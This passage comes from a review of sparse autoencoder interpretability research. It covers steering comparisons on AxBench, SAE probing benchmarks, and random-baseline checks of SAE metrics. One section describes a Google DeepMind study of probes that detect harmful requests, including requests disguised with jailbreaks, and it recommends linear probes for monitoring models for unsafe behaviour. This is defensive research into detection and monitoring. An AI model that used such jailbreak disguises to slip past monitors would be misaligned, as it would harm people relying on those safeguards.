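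Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they had sampled different instructions or because ratings from an external language model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers.

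Suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Both score zero under the AxBench procedure, so their average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither answer both mentions the concept and stays on topic. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it raises the score most when many answers have a zero rating, as SAE-steered answers on AxBench usually did.

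This matters because the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the others are AxBench's published ones, which were not produced under the same procedure. The claim that filtered SAEs lead the methods of their kind at layer 31 rests on comparing their 0.470 under the new procedure with ReFT-r1's 0.401 under the old one. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues put the SAE at 90.7% of the best method's performance. That percentage is consistent with using LoRA's score of 0.602 as the best, but ReFT-r1 and LoReFT both scored higher.

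Filtering latents also filters concepts, since each concept in the test belongs to one latent. The average of 0.546 covers only the concepts whose latents passed, whereas the published scores of the other methods cover all 500. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained. At layer 20 the score fell from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01, then jumped to 0.546, which suggests that the group of concepts behind that last score may be small. An even comparison would average the other methods' scores over the same remaining concepts.

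The output score seems to measure something useful. In a separate experiment, Arad and colleagues counted how often the steered model produced any of the 20 listed tokens. Filtering by output score roughly doubled the count, while removing the same number of latents at random had no significant effect. This test is a little circular, because the output score depends on the same 20 tokens, but the AxBench judge's ratings also improved, and the judge is not given that list. The score takes about six seconds per latent to compute and needs no labelled data, so anyone steering with an SAE could use it to rule out latents before steering.

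### Interpretability as a guide to steering

Choosing latents by their descriptions assumes that an interpretable latent is also a good one to steer with. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested a version of this assumption with 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820. Each SAE got SAEBench's automated interpretability score and a steering score computed over 100 latents in the style of AxBench.

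The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE also steers better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is across whole SAEs, so it doesn't measure how well interpretability predicts steering for individual latents within an SAE, which are what a user has to choose between.

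The correlation seemed to depend on sparsity. It was 0.54 among the SAEs with an L0 of about 50 and roughly zero or below among those with an L0 above 500. With just 15 SAEs at each level, though, only the correlation for the sparsest group is clearly distinguishable from chance. AxBench had used SAEs with a fairly high L0 because those were the ones with descriptions on Neuronpedia, and Jørgensen and Hansen later used sparser SAEs partly for this reason.

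The same study proposed the new rule for choosing latents that came up in the first section. Amplify one latent, look at the $k$ most likely next tokens, and compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

before and after. The rule prefers latents that change $C_k$ the most in either direction. It takes no account of which tokens become more likely, so it finds latents with a large effect on the output and leaves the description to say what the effect is. On average it improved steering scores by 52.52% over choosing by output score. Among the latents it selected, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

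That gain comes on top of any improvement from the output score, so even the first reply to AxBench had left SAEs some way below the best steering performance they could reach. The size of the gain is less certain. For each SAE, the procedure sorts latents into tiers by the size of the change, tests subsets of them for steering, and keeps the best subset. This will exaggerate the benefit unless the final scores come from answers that weren't used to choose the subset. An ordinary user of the rule would also have to run those steering tests.

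### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with labels written by people. Their source was Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts, for example with "baseball". They took eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and matched tags to the latents of sparse Gemma Scope SAEs (L0 of about 10) at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. For each forum, the procedure was as follows:

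1. For every latent and every post, compute the fraction of the post's tokens on which the latent is active.
2. Treat the latent as a detector for a tag, which fires when this fraction exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold that works best.
3. Score each pairing of latent and tag with a variant of the F1 score that penalises false alarms heavily, as if the tag applied to only one post in 1,000.
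4. Discard tags with too few posts (they settled on a minimum of 50) and latents with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs.

For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and repeated the choosing and scoring over many splits of the answers. This is much more careful than choosing from five answers.

On several forums the SAEs scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA entry. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the SAEs had closed most of the gap on the concept rating, so most of the overall difference must have come from fluency and following the instruction. This fits the authors' description of steering with latents as a kind of controlled damage to the model.

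They developed the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, adjusting its settings by hand to improve concept ratings. Scores improved similarly on layer 17, which they had not used during development, so the gain doesn't come from fitting the settings to one layer. It may not extend to other models. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public set of SAEs, and one failed attempt isn't enough to tell whether the SAEs, the settings or the procedure caused the failure.

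Some low scores may also have been due to judging errors. A latent labelled "Spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave the output 0 for concept. A latent labelled "cavalry" turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and that output also scored 0. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

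### Tuning, labels or easier concepts?

The rebuttal changed the strengths, the sparsity, the labels, the latents and the concepts, and any of these changes could have raised the score. The paper's control runs narrow down the possible causes considerably.

The choice of steering strength seems to explain little of the SAEs' low scores. AxBench had already chosen the strength for each concept, though from too few answers. To reproduce the original SAE entry, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and the result seems to have been close to AxBench's. If noisy choices of strength had been holding the SAEs back, this run should have scored clearly higher.

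Sparsity doesn't explain much either. SAEs with a higher L0 steered about as well as sparser ones when the same procedure picked the latents. Removing the output-score filter also made only a modest difference. The remaining possible explanations are the use of labels to pair latents with concepts, and the concepts used.

AxBench partly tests whether labels improve SAE steering when the concepts stay fixed. Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each of the 500 concepts, and steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen also used labels to find good detectors, and steering improved a great deal. The two studies used different data and different rules for picking latents. But Wu and colleagues also had to use a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without an excellent match.

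Keeping only the 50 best pairs changes the question. AxBench measures how well a method can steer towards a concept that somebody else has chosen, while the rebuttal tests whether there are some concepts towards which SAE latents steer well, which is easier to show. Somebody who wants the model to write about a particular subject can train LoRA or compute a difference in means for it, but may find no match for it among the 50 pairs.

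The concepts were also easier. Prompting scored clearly higher on them too, even though it doesn't involve latents, thresholds or strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands a simple tag like "baseball" better than a typical Neuronpedia description. They compare their results with the published LoRA score, which is for other concepts and layers, and LoRA would probably have improved on the simpler tags too. To support the claim that SAEs perform about on par with LoRA, they would have needed to train and test LoRA on the same tags.

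They answer one form of this objection. If simple tags only made the judge's work easier, they argue, SAEs and prompting should have gained equally, but the SAEs caught up on the concept rating. This is some evidence that the latents really do produce the concepts they are paired with. The evidence is weaker if prompting was already near the maximum of 2, because the SAEs could then have caught up just because their scores had more room to rise.

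Another control is evidence that selecting latents does help. Jørgensen and Hansen scored the latents their procedure had chosen against the old Neuronpedia descriptions, and these latents still steered better than random latents with the same kind of description, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the new tags. However, the procedure discards rare tags, so the chosen latents are likely to be about popular subjects, which may be easier to steer towards by any method.

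It is odd that choosing latents by detection worked at all, because Arad and colleagues had found detection to be of little use for steering. The results may differ because the two papers measure different kinds of detection. The input score is based on which single token activates a latent, so a latent for the word "primary" scores well. The rebuttal selects latents that stay active over a large part of a post, which are more likely to respond to the subject of a text than to one of its words. A latent that responds to the subject could well influence what the model writes next, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

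Little of the improvement seems to come from tuning in the narrow sense of finding better settings for the same latents and concepts. Most of it seems to come from using labels to choose and name the latents, and from leaving out the concepts that had no good latent. The controls can't separate these two effects. An experiment could separate them by fixing a list of tags in advance, giving every method the same posts to learn from, and counting a missing latent as a failure.

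### The rivals had shortfalls too

Like SAEs, some of the methods that beat them on AxBench may have performed below their best. Wu and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths for the methods that needed training, using only ten concepts. To save compute, they chose the settings for ReFT-r1, the linear probe and the supervised steering vector by how well each method detected concepts, although their results show that better detection doesn't necessarily mean better steering. ReFT-r1 might therefore have scored above 0.543 on steering if its settings had been chosen for steering.

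The supervised steering vector's low score is more suspicious. The vector is a direction trained to make the model produce the example answers. It scored 0.026, while LoReFT, which learns from the same answers with the same kind of loss, scored 0.741. LoReFT is more flexible, but that difference seems very large. During training, the vector is added to the activations at strength 1. In the steering test, Wu and colleagues multiplied it by a factor and by the largest activation they had measured, as they did for difference-in-means. This gives a sensible range of strengths for the other directions, which they had scaled to length one. The steering vector had no fixed length, so the range may not have included any strength near the one used in training. This is only an inference from the published description, and a single run at strength 1 would settle it.

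ReFT-r1 shows how much the methods competing with SAE steering can improve. It edits activations along a single direction, as the probe and the steering vector do, and its training objective combines theirs, yet it scored more than five times as high as either. People who improve SAE steering and then compare it with older scores for other methods may be repeating the mistake they found in AxBench, because those methods could also have been improved.

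Even prompting was not fully tuned. AxBench used one prompt per concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and did not test alternatives. Searching over ten prompts per concept would take little compute, and it could only widen prompting's lead on the data used for the search.

### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. They did not train it to respond to directions added to its activations. The published scores fit this account. The average for prompting rose from 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE average stayed at about 0.165 and LoRA's fell a little.

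The AxBench task also suits prompting because a person can state it in one sentence, and a model that is good at following instructions needs no other help. The benchmark rewards a model for inserting a stated concept into an answer where it may not belong, and the template for writing the prompts includes an instruction to do this even if the concept seems out of place.

The reply is that users can already prompt the model. Prompting needs no access to the activations, no SAE and no labelled examples. Someone who only wants the model to mention baseball has no reason to use a more complicated method that works less well, regardless of how the model became good at following instructions. Wu and colleagues wanted to learn whether steering is a practical alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, so they had to include prompting in the comparison.

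Prompting belongs in the comparison when the goal is control, and SAE steering has scored below it in every published comparison on this benchmark. But AxBench uses only ordinary, cooperative requests. Wu and colleagues mention that users can bypass prompts with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions. The AxBench scores don't show whether SAE steering would do better in those cases.

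The objection is stronger when the goal is to understand the model. Jørgensen and Hansen want to know whether a latent labelled "baseball" represents baseball, and amplifying it is a way to check. A good prompt shows that the model can write about baseball but provides no evidence about the latent. The concept rating is also more relevant here than the overall score, because a latent can have the right label and still damage the model's fluency when amplified. The useful baseline would be a difference-in-means direction computed from the same tagged posts, since it would show whether the SAE's dictionary adds anything to what the labels already provide.

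## Probing benchmarks: when stronger baselines removed the advantage

In the AxBench dispute, critics said SAEs had lost because researchers used them badly. The opposite happened in probing, where SAE probes seemed to have an advantage that faded once the researchers who had reported it chose the winning methods more carefully and built better baselines.

### The first result

The project began as a two-week sprint in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels wrote it up as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

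A probe fitted to thousands of raw activation values can easily fit accidental patterns in a small or badly labelled training set. The researchers reasoned that a probe fitted to a hundred latents, each standing for a meaningful concept, should be less prone to this error. To test this, they collected more than 60 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on subjects such as spam, sentiment and grammar, and took activations for them from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they kept the 100 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on them.

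They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When the two researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and with more labels flipped, on over 60%. The post recommended adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit.

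The baselines in the scarce-data test were not weak. Kantamneni and Engels tried five baseline methods and used whichever scored best on the test data, which inflates the baseline score. They also picked their SAE by its win rate on the test data, so that win rate is inflated too. The bigger problem was counting wins. With a few dozen training examples, any probe's score depends heavily on luck, so two equally good methods will each win on some datasets. And a method that wins 27% of the time helps users only if they can tell in advance when it will win.

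A note at the top of the post now says that the results are "substantially more negative" and that SAE probes are not a useful addition after all.

### The Quiver of Arrows

The full paper, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets and replaced the win count with a design called the "Quiver of Arrows". The quiver is the set of methods a practitioner has available, and SAE probes are a new arrow. For each dataset, the researchers did the following:

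1. Train every baseline, and pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training.
2. Record that method's AUC on separate test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the candidates and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If $P$ is the set of baselines, the result is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P \,\cup\, \text{SAE}} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}.$$

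$\Delta$ is zero when the SAE probe loses on validation data, and negative when it wins there by luck but does worse on the test data. The average $\Delta$ over datasets is therefore positive only if SAE probes are sometimes better and we can identify those cases from validation results.

All five baselines read the raw activation at the last token of the text:

- logistic regression;
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activations to the few directions along which they vary most;
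- k-nearest neighbours, which labels an example by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

Each baseline had ten hyperparameter settings. SAE probes also had ten, but used only logistic regression. This restriction probably did little to lower their performance, because logistic regression was the best baseline more often than any other.

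Kantamneni and colleagues also did some tuning for the SAEs. They first trained probes on every Gemma Scope SAE available at layer 20, with various numbers of latents. Width hardly mattered, while a higher L0 and more latents both helped. They then kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) and fitted probes to 16 or 128 latents of each. They based this choice on test scores, which slightly favours the SAEs, but having several similar SAE probes in the quiver makes it more likely that a bad one is selected by chance. They acknowledge this, but report that the best SAE probe also trailed the best baseline when they compared test scores directly.

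### Four difficult regimes

With 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Little gain was expected, because the supposed benefit of a small set of meaningful inputs should be small when data are plentiful. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways.

| Regime | What they changed | Comparison | Average result |
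|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of Arrows | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | Quiver of Arrows | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind from the training texts, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

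The quiver doesn't work for the last two regimes because it relies on validation data that resemble the test data. In the other regimes, it selected SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. When there were very few examples, this was partly because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

Label noise had been the post's most encouraging result. In a follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh say that they had been taking the highest test score, and that when they used validation scores instead, they could not reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better on a noisy dataset. This can't fully explain the change, because the paper's label-noise test doesn't choose between methods. That test also uses more datasets and a much narrower SAE than the post did. The SAE probe still does better in many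 individual cases in the paper's appendix, so it may have a small advantage on certain noisy datasets.

The covariate-shift result has a clearer cause, at least for one dataset, where the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The sprint post attributes this to Google having trained the SAEs mainly on English text. If so, the failure comes from a gap in the training data and not a limit of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also chose an SAE with an L0 of 114 for this test because its latents had public descriptions, although they had just found that a higher L0 works better for probing.

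Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar overall for the first three regimes. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the choice of design is unlikely to explain why SAEs showed no advantage.

### A pooled baseline that looked fair

A probe that uses only the last token's activations may miss information from earlier in the text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took each SAE latent's highest activation across all tokens and reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They pooled the baseline's raw activations the same way, taking the highest value of each entry in the activation vector.

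Taking the maximum across tokens affects latents and raw activations differently, so applying it to both may not make the comparison fair. If a latent stands for one concept, its highest activation measures the strongest sign of that concept anywhere in the text. The individual entries of a raw activation usually have no such meaning, and taking the maximum of each one combines values from different tokens into a vector that may be unlike any activation the model produced. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum works poorly for raw activations.

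They built a baseline suited to raw activations instead. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the attention-pooled probe computes

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}.$$

The probe learns two vectors from the labelled examples. The vector $v$ detects the concept at each token, as an ordinary linear probe does, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. On a hate-speech dataset, the probe reached an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.722 for last-token logistic regression. On a dataset about which places are in Manhattan, it reached 0.872, compared with 0.780 for logistic regression.

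| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets the SAE won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Much of the ninefold increase in the SAE's win rate in the second row comes from pooling, because the SAE probe there uses the whole text and the competing probe uses one token. When a pooled baseline was available, the win rate fell by more than half, a drop that someone who stopped at the second row would have missed.

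These percentages match only one, nine and four wins out of the 46 datasets listed in the appendix, though the text mentions 60. The third row also changes two things at once, by adding the new baseline and by using validation data for selection on both sides. The SAE probes got no attention pooling of their own, which might have helped them too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the 19.6% was inflated, but 8.7% is not a precise measure of the remaining advantage.

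### Reconciling the positive results

Other researchers still report that SAE classifiers outperform baselines. Gallifant and colleagues found this in 2025 with Gemma models, public SAEs and pooled latents, but their baseline used raw activations at the last token only, like the one in the second row of the table. A pooled baseline might have reversed their result.

Lamsiyah and colleagues advise against going that far. Both teams tried pooling, so pooling alone can't explain why they disagree. They also used different datasets, numbers of latents, and methods of training the classifier. Gallifant and colleagues gave the classifier every latent in the dictionary and converted each one to 1 or 0 depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried that conversion on their own datasets, it made the SAE probes worse. The better baseline clearly shrank the SAE probes'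 lead in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested whether it would do the same in Gallifant and colleagues' experiments.

Bail and colleagues trained the sparse representation for the classification task, so their good results don't contradict the negative ones for ordinary SAEs. To find out which difference matters, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose varying the pooling, the choice of latents and the classifier while keeping the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning budget fixed.

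### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a single task but put much more effort into the SAEs. In 2025 research notes, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe probes for harmful intent, meaning that the user is asking for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. They wanted a probe that would keep working on unfamiliar prompts and, like Kantamneni and Engels, expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to do this better than a dense probe, which uses the whole raw activation vector.

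Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a role. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training set, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

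The first results disappointed them, and they suspected the SAEs. Google had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for its chat model on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, so concepts specific to chat might be missing. The team therefore tried several remedies:

- training new SAEs from scratch on chat data;
- fine-tuning the existing SAEs on chat data, from different starting SAEs and from an earlier point in training;
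- resetting some latents before fine-tuning, to make room for new concepts;
- adding the prompts from the probing task to the SAE's training data.

Training on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The choice of variant made little difference. Smith and colleagues caution that their set-up may be too noisy to separate the variants, but a remedy that closed the whole gap would have been visible.

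The dense probe left almost no room for improvement, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. SAE probes on a single latent did much worse. With five or more latents they came close to the dense probe, and with about 20 they fitted the training data. But they lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts than the dense probe did, which was the opposite of the prediction. Two rules for choosing the latents gave similar results.

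To narrow down the cause, the team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which removes the limit on the number of latents and any mistake in choosing them. On familiar data, this probe scored at most 0.0024 lower than a probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. The reconstruction must therefore have left out information useful for recognising harmful intent in new forms. Better selection of latents could not have recovered that information, though a better SAE might.

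Because the dense probe was nearly perfect, an SAE could at best have matched it. Smith and colleagues had taken this into account and would have considered a close result encouraging. Still, the test is poor evidence about tasks where dense probes struggle, which are the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues studied.

The SAEs may also have improved the dense probe's results. While inspecting latents, the team noticed one that fired on question marks and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences from the data. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks and then failed on unfamiliar prompts. The published comparison doesn't measure this benefit because both methods used the cleaned data.

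After these results, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that the probing study alone would not have led them to do this. They also considered other researchers' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something), and the scarcity of clear successes. They kept SAEs as one tool among others, and said it is extremely hard to tell whether a problem is fixable or fundamental.

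The DeepMind study and the 113-dataset study are not independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of a Gemma-2-9B model. An unusual flaw in those SAEs would affect both studies. But several of the researchers had built Gemma Scope and had good reason to want it to succeed, so there is little reason to worry that they misunderstood the method.

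### One layer for every task

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. A commenter on the follow-up post objected that this is unfair to SAE probes, because the model might represent a concept with a few clear features at some other layer and only indirectly at layer 20. A dense probe can still do fairly well at layer 20 by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to a few latents can't.

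A reply in the thread accepted that the choice "favours probes somewhat over SAEs", but doubted that it made a big difference. That seems a reasonable guess, but choosing a setting to suit only one side can leave the other under-tuned. The objection is more serious for probes with 16 latents than for those with 128, which can combine more information. The commenter also suggested adding every method to the quiver at several layers and using the validation data to choose among them. Gemma Scope covers other layers, so this wouldn't require training new SAEs.

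The same commenter doubted that even an ideal SAE, with one latent for every true feature, would do better in this comparison. Some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, may depend on many features at once, or on something the model doesn't represent linearly at any layer. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect dictionary might offer only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure that an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe. These doubts make the SAE probes' poor results weaker evidence that the SAE learned the wrong features, but they give no reason to prefer SAE probes as classifiers.

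### Choosing latents by meaning

Both studies picked latents by statistics. A person could instead read the descriptions and discard latents that match the training data only by accident, which seems to be the point of having interpretable latents. A purely automatic test might therefore miss the main benefit of an SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this on three of the datasets with covariate shift. They took the eight latents with the largest class differences, had one language model describe them, and had another, OpenAI's o1, rank them by relevance to the task. They then dropped the low-ranked ones. Two probes improved, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the third didn't. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

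The "living room" dataset shows how such a ranking can go wrong. The latent that o1 ranked last was described as being about laboratory equipment, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, 0.648. Either its description was wrong or the test texts contained an accidental pattern.

This only partly answers the objection, because the language model ranks just eight latents that a formula has already picked, while a human expert could search the whole dictionary. But an experiment with human experts would also need a strong baseline, in which someone else gets the same amount of time to improve the dense probe, for example by inspecting its mistakes and cleaning the data.

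### Classification and discovery

A classification benchmark uses concepts that are already labelled, so it can't test whether SAEs can find concepts nobody had thought to name. In the discussion under the follow-up post, one participant agreed that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery, but had hoped SAEs would be more broadly useful. The participant asked for practical tasks on which discovery would make a measurable difference.

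If losing at classification doesn't count against SAEs as tools for discovery, it seems right to require separate evidence that they are useful for discovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar practical distinction. They would start with a well-tuned supervised probe for a known target, and they find SAEs more compelling when a researcher can reuse one dictionary to explore many questions.

### When the baseline is also an interpretability method

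The implications of losing to a baseline depend partly on what kind of method the baseline is. A linear probe on activations is itself an interpretability method, so when it beats an SAE probe, the result is evidence against SAEs but supports looking inside the model. Smith and colleagues drew this conclusion and recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour that takes little compute.

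Neither study's main comparison includes a classifier that reads only the text, so their conclusions are about how SAEs compare with other ways of reading activations. If such a classifier had beaten the linear probe as well as the SAEs, the result would raise the question of whether the task needs access to activations at all.

The kind of baseline matters even more when the aim is explanation. XGBoost might reach a higher AUC than an SAE probe without explaining its answers. A baseline removes an SAE's advantage at explanation only if it produces a comparable explanation.

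Kantamneni and colleagues found that a logistic regression probe could reveal a dataset quirk that had seemed discoverable only with an SAE. The dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE latent separated the two groups fairly well and fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. At Nanda's suggestion, the researchers then ran their ordinary logistic regression probe on about 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens on which it scored highest. Most were punctuation, which pointed to the same explanation.

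The result was similar on CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text exposed sentences that seemed to be mislabelled, but so did the logistic regression probe. The latent was still right considerably more often than the probe on examples where a vote of three language models contradicted the original label. A probe trained to imitate the labels will copy some of their errors, which a single latent has little capacity to do. However, the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

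The SAE was not necessary in these cases, but it was easier to use. Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents, whereas the researchers had to devise the baseline version, and they did so only after they had learned from the SAE what to look for. A logistic regression probe also combines everything it has learned into one ranking of tokens, so Kantamneni and Engels expect that it would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important. An SAE could list that pattern as a separate latent. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to answer many such questions in a short time. SAEs might outperform the baseline there, which would be a person using a linear probe with the same deadline.

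## Random baselines and repeated runs

Careful tuning only helps a comparison if the score rises when a method gets better. Researchers can check this without knowing a model's true features by replacing something that should matter with random values to see whether the score drops, or by scoring the same SAE several times to see how much the result varies.

### SAEs on untrained language models

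Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. Another replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomised the rest. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

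A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers tested the descriptions by "fuzzing". In this test, a language model receives texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and its randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Some SAEs trained on ten times as much data gave similar results, so short training doesn't explain the overlap.

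A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on a single word, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but not in the randomised versions. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference. A high score is evidence that latents have simple descriptions, not that the model learned the concepts described. An SAE tuned to raise this score might get better at finding single words without getting better at finding abstract concepts.

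### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the dictionary directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary learn.

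The idea for the Soft-Frozen Decoder came from a JumpReLU SAE that had nearly reached its final explained variance after 5% of training, when most of its directions had hardly moved.

The abstract reports scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. In causal editing, a researcher changes latents to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan. The score averages success at changing that fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

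The last two comparisons use different baselines. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
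| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every task. The Frozen Decoder did well at probing and badly at editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder did the reverse. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but "come surprisingly close on some tasks" would be more accurate.

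### How random the baselines are

Both baselines with a frozen decoder train their encoder freely, and probing depends only on the encoder's output. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrated the second point by shuffling the dictionary directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent wrote in another latent's direction. Two probing scores and the automated interpretability score changed by no more than noise. A good probing score for the Frozen Decoder may therefore mean only that its encoder learned to detect concepts.

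The Soft-Frozen Decoder leaves room for learning in the dictionary too. A direction of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $r$ and training can choose it freely. If $u$ points along a feature, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out near-perfect matches but not a cosine of 0.6. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a free component of about 0.31, editing fell only to 0.681 and one-latent probing to 0.637.

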